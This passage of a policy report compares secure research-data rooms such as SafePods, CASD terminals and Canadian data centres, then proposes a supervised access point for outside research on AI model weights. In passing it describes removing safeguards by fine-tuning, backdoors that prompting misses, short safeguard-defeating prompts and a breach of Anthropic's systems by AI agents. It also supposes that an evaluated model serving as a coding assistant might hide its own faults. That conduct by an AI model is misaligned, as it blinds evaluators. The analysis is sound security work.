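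IAB, CASD, the UK Data Service and GESIS, a German social science institute, also host one another's access points through the International Data Access Network (IDAN). The four compared the rules in their own safe rooms and agreed on a common set, which Silberman reproduces. Staff must check each visitor's identity and have them sign in. The screen must have a privacy filter. Laptops are banned, and phones must go in a locker unless the researcher needs one to log in. Researchers may take notes but must leave them in the locker or let staff check them on the way out.

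Under these rules the door stays open so staff outside can see the researcher but not the screen, whereas SafePods keep the door closed. An open door lets staff intervene as soon as someone raises a phone, which a weekly review of footage can't do. But staff have to be nearby and paying attention, and there is no recording for a data owner to examine afterwards. For some highly sensitive data, the partners also require video recording, in a separate room or a separate part of the room.

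Several access systems are still needed despite the common rules. In Nuremberg, IAB provides the room and equipment for researchers using French or British data, but the French and British data services control access. CASD's *French and German data in the same secure environment* describes a pilot that brings the two countries' records together so that a researcher can compare them at one terminal.

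A newer German network, RDCnet, lets research data centres share guest workstations. It has common security standards and a joint booking system, which replaces error-prone emails between organisations. Each centre can keep its own remote-desktop system, and KonsortSWD's *Secure data access point network* offers a guide to setting up a secure terminal for those that need one. This flexibility makes the network easier for established centres to join than one with a single compulsory design. But a data service can't assume it will learn much about one workstation by inspecting another, so the network lacks the main benefit of a standard booth.

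### Staffed rooms in Canada

Statistics Canada manages secure research data centres on university campuses and in government buildings. Its *Research Data Centres* also mentions "Secure Access Points" for government employees in other approved locations. Academic researchers mainly use the campus centres. The Canada Foundation for Innovation's *Canadian Research Data Centre Network (CRDCN)* reports 33 campus centres, used by more than 2,500 researchers a year, with over 300 datasets.

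Researchers who use Canada's Research Data Centres need a security clearance and become "deemed employees" of Statistics Canada. The people who run the centres work for the agency, according to Nipissing University's *What is a Research Data Centre?*. They are therefore in a stronger position to turn away one of the host university's professors than a SafePod coordinator, who works for the host. They also know the data well enough to recognise a table that might reveal confidential information.

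Such staff make sense in Canada because each campus centre has about 76 researchers a year. The average SafePod is used far too little to justify a full-time ONS employee.

Researchers at member universities don't pay to use the centres. CRDCN's *Access and fee-for-service (AFFS) policy* sets a charge of $3,620 for each active project, which the network pays or the universities cover through an agreement between them. For a researcher working alone at a member university, a Canadian centre is free, while the French terminal is quite expensive.

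Canada is now adding remote access. Statistics Canada expected its "virtual" research data centre to start in 2023, but according to CIHR's later *Canadian Research Data Centre Network (CRDCN)*, it would start in 2025 and eventually cover most of the data. Researchers with eligible projects will be able to log in from their own computers. Those using highly sensitive data will have separate arrangements and will probably still have to visit a campus centre.

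### Data labs in New Zealand

Stats NZ, New Zealand's statistical office, approves rooms at other organisations where researchers can open its linked records on people and businesses. It has labs in Wellington, Auckland and Christchurch, and many universities and government agencies run their own, according to VHIN's *Using the datalab*. Researchers first need an approved project, confidentiality training and a signed secrecy agreement. Stats NZ staff handle everything that goes in or out of the system.

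The universities' rules suggest that these rooms rely on locks and the researchers themselves for security. Under the University of Waikato's *UoW site security and access policy*, approved users get an access card and have to keep the door closed. If a cleaner or an IT consultant comes in, everyone has to lock their session until that person leaves. Visitors don't get a card and are the responsibility of the approved researcher who brought them.

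The University of Auckland's lab is open from 7am to 11.30pm every day, according to the university's *Accessing the Stats NZ Database*. That is about 115 hours a week, compared with 30 for the SafePod at St Andrews. Long hours are much easier to offer when researchers can let themselves in with a card. But an access card is weaker than a passport check because it works for anyone who holds it. Another researcher might notice a stranger, but the lab may be otherwise empty late at night.

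### Approved organisations in the European Union

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, requires a university or research institute to be recognised as a research entity before its researchers can submit proposals to use confidential data. The organisation applies once, which takes about four weeks, and proposals take another eight to ten. Researchers used to have to visit Eurostat's own safe room to use the most detailed files. Since January 2022, they have also been able to use data from two surveys remotely, one on innovation in firms and the other on earnings, if their organisation completes a further accreditation. *NEW! Remote access to secure use files* (2022) announced the change, and Eurostat now refers generally to "accredited access points".

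Eurostat and the ONS both accredit the researcher's employer for remote access. IAB has also added remote access from researchers' workplaces. So in several countries, supervised rooms are becoming the option for data whose owners won't accept looser controls.

| Scheme | Mainly certifies | Check on the user | Supervision | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePod Network | Room | Passport or driving licence, then login | Coordinator at the start and end, camera | 22 booths in March 2026 |
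| CASD | Device | Card, PIN and fingerprint | None in the room | 1,417 terminals and 1,956 active accounts in 2025 |
| IAB guest sites | Room at a partner institution | Personal login, plus an identity check in IDAN rooms | Staff outside an open door in IDAN rooms | 21 sites |
| Canadian campus centres | Room | Security clearance | Statistics Canada's employees | 33 centres, over 2,500 researchers a year |
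| Stats NZ data labs | Room | Training and approval, access card at Waikato | Mainly other users, at Waikato | Labs in three cities, plus those of universities and agencies |
| Eurostat remote access | Organisation | Depends on the access point | Depends on the access point | Unknown |

### A fingerprint or a watched room

The French terminal, the SD-Box, is better at stopping someone using another person's account. The intruder in the UK Biobank case would also have needed the researcher's card, PIN and fingerprint to log in through one. A coordinator can stop an impostor only at the start of a session, while the SD-Box checks the user's fingerprint at every login, including after a break if the user has taken the card out.

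The fingerprint check protects much less if the accredited researcher is willing to help someone else get in. The researcher could log in and let a friend take over, and in a private office with the door shut, nobody would know. At a SafePod, the friend would first have to get past the coordinator or come in while the researcher held the door, and the camera might record it.

A SafePod also protects better against photographs and notes, which SD-Box users only promise not to take. SD-Box users have to remember to take out the card during a break, whereas a SafePod's screen switches off when the door opens.

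Physical tampering is a problem for both designs. The SD-Box is a sealed unit, but the screen and keyboard plug into the outside. Someone with a key to the office could attach a recording device to the screen cable and leave it there for months. That would be harder in a SafePod, where a coordinator can check the desk between sessions. In 2024 CASD's engineers studied hardware attestation, a way for the central computers to confirm that a terminal is genuine and unaltered. It would help expose a modified box, but probably not a passive recorder on a cable.

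For most data, the terminal seems the better choice because it protects well against stolen passwords and bulk copying, costs little to host and lets researchers work whenever they like. The watched room is then best kept for records that a single glimpse could expose.

Fingerprint checks and human supervision can also work together. A fingerprint reader in each SafePod would fix the weakness of checking identity only once, and the coordinator could still see whether two people had arrived for a booking made for one. IDAN already comes close to this where it puts a French terminal in a supervised room. The SafePod Network would have to persuade its data services to accept one fingerprint system, or install several, and researchers would need somewhere to enrol.

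### Whether SafePods were a world first

Before the September 2021 launch, SCADR announced that the network would be the world's first service to provide "a countrywide network of standardised safe settings". The claim is wrong if it means secure rooms that follow common rules across a country. Statistics Canada's campus centres date from around 2000. By 2012, IAB required its guest centres to meet the same security criteria as its own room in Nuremberg, and by July 2021 Stats NZ (2021) had described approved rooms from which researchers could connect.

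CASD supplied a standard access point for use at many universities before the network did. It designed the SD-Box in 2010 and had 652 of them in use by 2020. An SD-Box isn't a safe setting in SCADR's sense, though, because CASD supplies only the terminal and the host provides the office.

The claim is more convincing if "standardised" refers to the physical room. The Canadian, German and New Zealand hosts provide rooms in their own buildings, and the room layouts differ even when the rules are the same. None of the older schemes described here combined an identical booth at every site with a single accreditation for each data service. Even the IDAN partners, whose collaboration agreement dates from 2020, shared rules and access points but not a room design.

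The network's newer products are more like other countries' systems than the SafePod is. The SafePoint uses the host's own room, as in Canada and Germany. The planned SafePack resembles the SD-Box but adds a camera, and the network has not described a fingerprint reader for it.

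## What research on model weights needs and which risks a booth reduces

Everyone who books a SafePod wants to analyse records they can't take away. Researchers who study AI models want several kinds of access, and few of them need a copy of the weights. Each kind carries different risks, so a developer considering a supervised booth should start with what each study requires.

### Four kinds of access

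| Access | What the researcher can do | Example of a study |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Send text and read the replies | Test whether the model will help with a cyberattack |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Send training examples, then prompt the altered model | Find out how much extra training it takes to remove the safeguards |
| Reading and changing activations | See the numbers inside the model while it runs, and alter them | Find out which part of the model produces a false answer |
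| Holding the weights | Run and change the model on the researcher's own computers | Repeat an experiment years later without asking the developer |

Outside evaluators can learn more from prompting a model if the developer gives them more access than a public chat window does. The developer can let them use a version that it hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests, or switch off the filters that block dangerous replies. Some interfaces also return the probability that the model gave to each possible next word, which saves a lot of work when the answer a researcher is looking for is rare. If the model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 tries, a researcher would need about 30,000 tries to be 95% sure of seeing it, but could read its probability directly after one try.

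For fine-tuning, the developer trains a copy of the model on the researcher's examples and keeps the copy on its own servers. Fine-tuning is useful because a model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfill it. Training the model on a few hundred examples of compliance may remove the refusals and show what it can do.

Activations are the numbers a model calculates as it processes a text, layer by layer. They change with every prompt, while the weights stay the same. A researcher can run a model on a true statement and then on a false one, find a group of activations that differ, and copy their values from the first run into the second. If the model now treats the false statement as true, those activations probably help cause its answer. Reading them without changing them would have shown only a correlation.

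Researchers can do all of this while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) use "white-box access" to mean full access to activations and the ability to choose what the model is rewarded for in further training. They point out that a programming interface or a visit to the developer's premises can provide much of this access without the developer handing over the model.

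Researchers with a copy of the weights have two advantages over those who use an interface. They can try anything, while an interface supports only the operations its designers thought of. The developer also can't watch their tests, replace the model with an update or withdraw it. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) notes that developers often withdraw older models after a new release. But a developer could run researchers' own code on its servers and promise by contract to keep a model available for several years, which would meet most of the need at much lower risk than sending out a terabyte of weights.

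### The case for going beyond prompts

The argument over outside access predates the current models. In 2023 Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager wrote a report for GovAI, an AI policy research centre, on "structured access", meaning controlled interfaces that let outsiders study a model more deeply than the public can. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites their report, among others, for the claim that existing interfaces lacked the depth and flexibility much research needed.

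Charnock and colleagues cite *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that black-box access, which means prompting alone, is an unreliable way to detect backdoors. Backdoors are hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, which the tester would have to guess. Someone who can see the activations has at least a chance of noticing the hidden behaviour another way.

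*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for auditing models by prompting them. It treats this black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and points out that auditors can easily repeat their tests, that the results reflect how the system behaves in practice, and that the risks are lower than with deeper access. The argument is persuasive when an audit concerns only the model's replies, such as whether it rates job applicants differently by sex. It is weaker for rare and dangerous behaviour, because a thousand harmless replies don't rule out a harmful one.

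Outside evaluators still mostly work with prompts. According to Charnock and colleagues, those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues propose prompting for minor updates and white-box access for cases such as a big jump in capabilities or a release decision that depends on the result.

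That division seems sensible, but some of the evidence for deeper access comes from models whose weights are public, so how much more it would reveal about a leading closed model is partly a guess. An evaluator with only a week might also learn more from three extra weeks of prompting than from access to activations they have no time to analyse.

### What open-weight models can replace

Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models and study them without a booth, an approval or an output check. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) notes that once a model is public, guarding particular copies of it is pointless.

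A doctoral student who wants to develop a new way to detect lies from activations is usually better off with a strong open-weight model than with restricted access to a closed one. The student can work at night and show colleagues everything, and a sceptical reader can repeat the experiment.

But the student's result may not hold for another company's model. Developers use different data and training methods, so one model may have a backdoor or a tendency to deceive users that another lacks. Anyone who wants to know whether a particular model is safe to release has to test that model. The best closed models have also tended to be more capable than the best open ones, so a new dangerous capability is likely to appear first in a model that outsiders can't download.

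Computing power is another limit. A model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, takes up 1,000 GB at one byte each. A researcher would need 13 processors with 80 GB of memory each just to load it. Many university groups can't afford that hardware, which keeps them from studying the largest open-weight models. A booth would help them only if it came with access to computing power, such as a developer's servers.

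It is probably most efficient to develop methods on open-weight models and use access to closed models mainly to apply them. This would also reduce the number of outsiders who need deep access. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people a developer should authorise to access its weights. Some thought weights couldn't be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical. RAND thinks restricted interfaces can ease the conflict, because a person who can only request activations is much less dangerous than one who can copy files.

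### Why weights need a different defence from microdata

A row of microdata may take up 200 bytes, which a visitor could copy onto a scrap of paper or photograph in a second. The weights of the trillion-parameter model are five billion times as large. If a screen showed 2,000 weights at a time and someone photographed one screen every second, copying them all would take nearly 16 years. Watching the screen therefore does little to prevent the theft of weights.

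The limit that matters is the network's egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a computer system in a given time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an attacker can't have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. At 1 GB a day, copying the trillion-parameter model would take about 1,000 days, even if the thief used the whole allowance every day and nobody noticed.

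The same limit would be useless for microdata. 1 GB holds five million rows of 200 bytes, so a thief could remove an entire administrative file in a day without exceeding it. UK data services therefore rely on output checks and supervised rooms instead. A developer that copied their arrangements without adding an egress limit would leave its model weights poorly protected.

The figure of 1,000 days doubles if the developer stores each parameter in two bytes, and falls if a thief can compress the weights first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) treats compression as a serious possibility but still calls upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences. The figure also depends on a single limit covering all the researchers. If ten people could each take out 1 GB a day, a group that controlled all ten accounts could copy the model in 100 days.

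RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Who is right probably depends partly on what the system is for. A service that sends a million customers 1,000 words each a day produces about 6 GB of text, so it can't stay within 1 GB unless it compresses the text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* reports that text compresses much better than weights, which would let developers set tighter limits. A separate system for a few dozen researchers could stay within 1 GB much more easily, since that is roughly 170 million words.

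However, a tight limit on the research system doesn't protect the copies of the model that serve customers. A thief would choose whichever copy is easiest to steal. If the developer sets up an extra copy for outsiders, the developer also has to guard that one.

A SafePod's terminal displays programs that run elsewhere, so the picture on the screen is itself data leaving the developer's system. At one megabit a second, six and a half hours of that picture would be about 2.9 GB, nearly three times the daily limit. The developer could send only text, which would be awkward for researchers who work with charts. Or it could exempt the picture from the limit and rely on the terminal, the locked cupboard and the camera to stop anyone from recording it. The booth would then help protect the weights, but only because of that exemption.

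An egress limit also can't prevent imitation. A competitor can train a new model on an existing model's replies (distillation), and 170 million words a day is plenty of material. RAND lists distillation among the threats to weights and recommends limiting how many queries each login can make. The developer has to enforce those limits too, since a coordinator at a university can't know how many queries are normal.

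### Architecture, training methods and hazardous outputs

A developer also has secrets that are small enough for one person to carry out. RAND points out that an engineer could memorize a model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work to training methods and other technical know-how. Some of these insights take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, but a person can explain others in a few sentences. They can leak through a conversation or a visible screen, and a thief can use them to improve several generations of models.

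Hazardous outputs are also small. An evaluator who tests a model without its safeguards may end up with a page of instructions for causing serious harm, and a prompt that reliably defeats a public model's safeguards might be only a few sentences long.

| Secret | Rough size | Could one photograph be enough? | Most important control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's record | A few hundred bytes | Yes | Supervised room |
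| Microdata file with five million rows | 1 GB | No | Output check |
| Model weights | 1,000 GB or more | No | Egress limit |
| Architecture | A few pages | Often | Interface that reveals as little as possible |
| Training method | A few sentences to thousands of lines of code | Sometimes | Keeping it away from visitors |
| Hazardous output | A sentence to a few pages | Yes | Supervised room and a log of all prompts |

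Hazardous model outputs are the closest match to the confidential records that SafePods protect. A stranger could learn the contents of a page by reading it over the researcher's shoulder, and an egress limit would not detect this. A locked door and a ban on phones are therefore worth having for an evaluation likely to produce such outputs.

The case for a booth is weaker with training methods, because most outside researchers don't need to see them and the developer can leave them off the research system. Architecture is harder to hide from someone who studies activations. The researcher has to know roughly how many layers the model has, and the length of each list of activations reveals how wide it is. Charnock and colleagues warn that even next-word probabilities can reveal such details. A booth can keep the architecture from passers-by, but the researcher will remember it, so the developer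 has to rely on a confidentiality agreement.

A visitor could also misuse the model during the session, for example by asking a version without safeguards for help with a real cyberattack. This would look like ordinary typing on camera, but the developer could detect it from the prompt log if a person or an automated system reviewed the log in time.

### What the booth adds

A booth helps most against people who want to use a researcher's account from somewhere else. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged that even amateurs could feasibly attack by using exposed passwords or tricking people into giving up access. If the research system accepts connections only from certified booths, a criminal in another country can't log in from there with a stolen password.

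The identity check also discourages shared logins. A busy evaluation team might share one account, which makes the developer's log much less useful for investigating problems. Because each session requires a separate booking and a passport, the developer can trace a suspicious request to one person, or to two if they share the booth.

The booth's hardened computer is also more difficult to attack than an ordinary laptop, which matters because a researcher known to be working on an unreleased model is an attractive target.

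Deterrence should work about as well for model weights as it does for microdata. It won't stop someone who took the job to steal secrets, a threat RAND lists separately as "candidate placement".

A developer could get some of these benefits without a booth. The second of RAND's five security levels already includes physical security keys at login and limits connections to an internal network or an encrypted private one. A managed laptop with a security key would stop most criminals who have only a password. The French access terminals, which check a fingerprint at each login, would be even more secure. A developer should therefore pay for a supervised room when the researcher will see hazardous text or a closely guarded design, and choose something simpler for a study of harmless prompts.

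### Attackers a booth won't stop

Each of RAND's five levels describes how capable an attacker a developer's security should withstand. The table shows the resources RAND assigns to each type of attacker and an estimate of how much a booth would help against each.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | Help from a booth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Blocks use of a stolen password from elsewhere |
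| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | The same, plus a cleaner computer |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million, or one insider with access | Some help against a dishonest visitor, none against the developer's staff |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Very little |
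| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Remote booths don't fit the requirements |

An agency with $10 million could easily get around a library's check-in desk, for example by recruiting a researcher, pressuring a coordinator or attacking the booth's equipment. It would be more likely to ignore the booth and attack the developer. RAND identifies 38 ways of stealing weights, in nine categories, and warns that strong protection against one category doesn't make up for a gap in another. A booth mainly reduces the risks from stolen logins and physical access to the researcher's computer.

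Under RAND's SL5 recommendations, developers would keep weights on a network with no outside connection, except where customers are using the model. A university researcher couldn't connect to that network from a booth, however secure the booth was. Anyone who needed to study the isolated copy would have to travel to the developer's safe room, so a local access point would lose its main advantage.

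RAND said in 2024 that no developer could yet achieve SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led that work, has since proposed a national programme to reach it, and the first version of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, followed in 2026. But in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart said that developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' laptops, although she expected this to become less common. RAND's SL2 already rules this out, and a developer that allows it should end the practice before considering booths for outsiders.

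Booths fit better with the separate levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose for protecting training methods and other know-how. Their fourth level restricts remote work to approved fixed locations, bans outside devices from secure research areas, and calls for privacy screens. A SafePod already resembles such a location, though it would need soundproofing and shielding against radio signals to meet the level's other requirements. The fifth level allows no remote work on protected insights.

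The experts in the study disagreed about the more elaborate physical measures. Several with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielding and soundproofing were worth the cost, but most of those with a background in intelligence thought they were essential against states. Both views are compatible with using an ordinary booth against lesser threats.

The developer's own staff are a bigger risk than visitors because they have wider access and work near the secrets all year. Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a sophisticated recording device in one of its San Francisco offices, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). The authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding it. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials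 described the incident as an effort to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights.

Whatever the court decides, a recorder in a meeting room could pick up plans and training methods but not a terabyte of weights. A booth for outside researchers would have made no difference. Still, two people talking in a SafePod can reveal as much as a photograph of the screen.

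Attackers can also get in through suppliers. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that a security start-up called Cathedral used AI agents to find paths into Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems. The agents got in through third-party software, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion and said the intrusion did not reach model weights.

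The intruder in the business systems didn't reach the weights, which is reassuring but doesn't show that a more determined one would have failed. Business systems can also contain information about outside researchers that would help an intruder, such as their names, projects and work schedules. A booth also adds suppliers that the developer would have to assess.

### Long jobs, large outputs and coding assistants

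A booth also has to suit the way AI researchers work. An economist can often run a regression within one visit, but fine-tuning a large model or collecting its activations on thousands of texts may take all night. The job can continue on the developer's servers after the researcher leaves, but if it fails because of a misspelled file name, the researcher won't find out until the next visit. Someone who can book only one slot a week could lose a month to four such mistakes.

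The developer could solve this fairly easily by sending an automatic message with the job's status: running, finished or broken. Such a message would reveal almost nothing about the model. The researcher would still have to return to the booth to fix a broken job.

Short evaluations are harder to fit in. The SafePod at Nottingham is open for 32.5 hours a week, so an evaluator with one week to test an unreleased model would have at most that much access, compared with 168 hours through an ordinary interface. Waiting up to three days for a booking to be confirmed would use up nearly half of the week. These limits would worsen the time pressure that Charnock and colleagues describe, unless the developer reserved slots in advance or gave evaluators several more weeks.

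Outputs are a bigger difficulty because activations take up so much space. For example, a model with 100 layers and 16,000 activations per layer for each token (a word or part of a word) would produce 3.2 MB per token at two bytes per activation. A daily limit of 1 GB would let researchers take out the activations for about 310 tokens, or roughly 230 words of text. Researchers who need activations for millions of words have to analyze them on the developer's system and take away only the results.

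Staff can check a table of microdata results by reading it, but nobody can tell by reading a file of 16 million numbers whether it is a harmless research result or contains something the researcher shouldn't have. Staff can approve charts, averages and short examples quite easily, but many researchers also want to publish the tools they have built.

Some of those tools are small. A simple lie detector for this model might be 16,000 numbers, one for each activation in a layer, and take up 32 KB. Its size would reveal the model's width, but perhaps the developer could accept that. A catalogue of a million patterns in the same layer would take up 32 GB, which is a month's allowance. If the developer refuses to release the catalogue, other researchers can't check the work unless they get access too.

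Many researchers now rely on AI coding assistants to write and correct experimental code, and the usual assistants send that code to an outside company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list leaks through these assistants as a threat to a developer's know-how, and at their fourth level they allow only assistants that run locally. A sealed booth would block the outside services, and without a local assistant, a researcher would have to write all the code by hand and would get much less done in a four-hour slot.

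AI developers are better placed than a statistical office to deal with this, because they can run one of their own models as an assistant inside the research system. But the developer could then see how an independent evaluator designs the tests, sometimes before the evaluator has run them. If the assistant is the model being evaluated, it might also make mistakes that hide its own faults. An older model or an open-weight one would be safer for that kind of study, even if it writes worse code.

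An assistant that works on its own for hours also weakens the identity check. The coordinator can confirm who gave the instructions, but by the next morning the assistant may have run hundreds of experiments that nobody has looked at. The developer needs a log of everything the assistant does and limits on which operations it may carry out without the researcher's approval.

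## Specifying a certified access point for model weights

In 2026 the leading AI developers began letting outside assessors study their internal systems, usually at the developers' own offices. A certified access point would move part of that work to a supervised room near the assessor. Nobody appears to have built one for model weights, but most of the parts have been tried in lawsuits, research services and a few pilots.

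### Who gets more than the public interface

Many outside evaluators still work through an interface, although some can now reach unreleased models that way. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could also read the raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

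Government institutes rely on the developers' cooperation too. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Anthropic has described daily contact with the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, during critical phases of testing. When Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos model as too dangerous to release, the UK institute was the only non-American body with access to judge the model's safety, according to CEPA, a policy research organisation. Little public information exists about whether government testers work in a controlled room. On 1 October 2026 the AI Security Institute announced that it had changed the security of its frontier evaluations and still had work to do.

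On-site access is newer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first on-site assessment of a developer's internal systems. Several more have followed.

| Assessor | Developer | People and time | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2026 | Anthropic | One person, three weeks | Covered only some of the systems that monitor internal AI agents |
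| METR and Redwood Research, July and August 2026 | OpenAI | Six days on site | Couldn't query the model involved in the incident they were investigating |
| METR, from October 2026 | Anthropic | Six people | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research, announced November 2026 | OpenAI | Six people, four months | Must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff it hasn't approved |
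| Transluce, from December 2026 | OpenAI | Six weeks | Can't publish results about internal-only models |

Anthropic calls METR's current access "employee-like" in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR's staff use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions.

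OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* then named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the scheme was much narrower than the promise, partly because no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time. Transluce agrees with the critics on one point, describing its access in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* as "not comparable" to an employee's.

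Goodfire's assessment is the closest to the research a booth might support, because its staff will analyse the numbers inside OpenAI's models. But the assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks a lot like contract work. None of the assessors that Anthropic and OpenAI have named is a university team, so academics mostly depend on public interfaces and open-weight models.

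The law doesn't fill that gap. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to use qualified independent evaluators. Charnock and colleagues point out in a January 2026 paper that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. Illinois requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. A developer could satisfy both rules with a contractor working in its own office.

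No current proposal seems to include a SafePod-like network for weights. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* takes one idea from trusted research environments, the check on material before it leaves the company. It accepts that assessors could in theory work remotely but focuses on visits to the developer. The specification below is therefore original analysis that no developer has tested or agreed to.

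### Inspection rooms in lawsuits

Courts have already made AI developers show secrets to people they have reason to distrust. Lawyers for Sarah Silverman and other writers, who are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, agreed with the company on terms for inspecting its training data. According to Futurism, the inspection must take place in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, on a computer with no internet connection. Lawyers for the New York Times have also inspected ChatGPT's code in a closed room, according to Business Insider's *Why The New York Times' lawyers are inspecting OpenAI's code* (2024).

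Patent cases offer a closer model for a booth because the room can be outside the company's premises. Charnock and colleagues describe a procedure from the federal court in Northern California in which the company puts its source code on a secured computer at its lawyers' offices, and the other side reads it there. Nobody may take copies away, and the lawyers log every inspection.

These rooms show that a company can let a hostile reader see its code without handing over a copy. They work partly because a judge can settle disputes and punish anyone who breaks the rules. Research access has no judge, so somebody else has to do that job.

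News publishers suing OpenAI lost data from their inspection and had to redo the work, which took many hours of staff and computer time, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder*. A researcher whose only copy of six weeks' work is on the developer's computers runs the same risk.

### Remote experiments and secure enclaves

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an American research service, lets people experiment on the inside of a large model without holding a copy. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) explains how. The researcher writes ordinary code that specifies where in the model to read or change activations. Software turns the code into a list of calculations and sends the list to NDIF, which runs it on an already loaded model and returns the results. For the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, NDIF splits the weights across many processors and sends each one the full list.

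Several researchers can share one loaded model, which reduces the cost for each. *eDIF* (2025) describes a project to build a compatible service in Europe.

NDIF hosts open-weight models, so a user who stole the weights would gain nothing. A developer running a similar service for a secret model would have to restrict which calculations a researcher can request. Otherwise, the researcher could ask for a layer's weights instead of its activations. Because each request is a list of calculations, software can check it before it runs.

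Secure enclaves address a different worry, that the developer will see the evaluator's test. An enclave is a part of a processor that encrypts its contents so that even the computer's owner can't read them, and it can prove which program it is running. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two tests of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in enclaves, one by Singapore's AI safety institute and the other by AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see their prompts or the model's replies.

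This was a big advance on the earlier pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* reports that the pilot used an open-source model as a stand-in for Anthropic's. The Gemini tests still involved only prompts and replies. A study that changes thousands of activations and uses each result to choose the next experiment would be much harder to agree on in advance. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, an account by someone who worked on OpenMined's software, reports that most of the friction came from governance and from people struggling to interpret the security guarantees, and little from computing.

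A certified access point could combine an enclave in the developer's data centre with a screen in a booth, because each provides a protection the other lacks. The enclave can hide the test from the developer, and the booth can control who reads the replies.

### What stays with the developer

The developer keeps the weights and runs every calculation. It sets up a research system separate from the one that serves customers. The research system has an interface like NDIF's that rejects any request for the weights. The booth contains a terminal, a screen and a keyboard, and accepts no storage devices.

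A session would go like this:

1. The coordinator checks the researcher's passport against the booking.
2. The researcher logs in with a fingerprint and a card, as French researchers do at their terminals, so that nobody else can take over after a break.
3. The researcher writes an experiment, and the research system checks it against the list of permitted operations.
4. The job runs on the developer's processors, overnight if necessary, and the results stay there.
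5. The researcher looks at the results on the screen and asks to take away the few that the study needs.

The data rate of the screen image needs its own limit. At one megabit a second each, ten booths would receive about 29 GB a day. If thieves could disguise weights as screen images, they could copy a 1,000 GB model in 35 days. Reducing the average rate to 100 kilobits a second would extend that to almost a year of daily use. That rate is probably enough for code and charts, which change only when the researcher does something, but video would be unusable.

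To avoid the news publishers' problem, the system should save each team's code, prompts and main results every night. An independent body would keep the encrypted copy. These files would count towards the daily limit on outgoing data, but they are small because they need not include the activations.

### A ladder for model access

The statistical office's access levels apply to whole datasets. For a model, the access level has to depend on what the researcher wants to do, because a researcher can use the same weights to answer a harmless question or to produce instructions for an attack.

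| Work | Least restricted place allowed |
|---|---|
| Prompting or fine-tuning a released model through the public service | Home |
| Reading and changing a released model's activations, with harmless prompts | Approved office |
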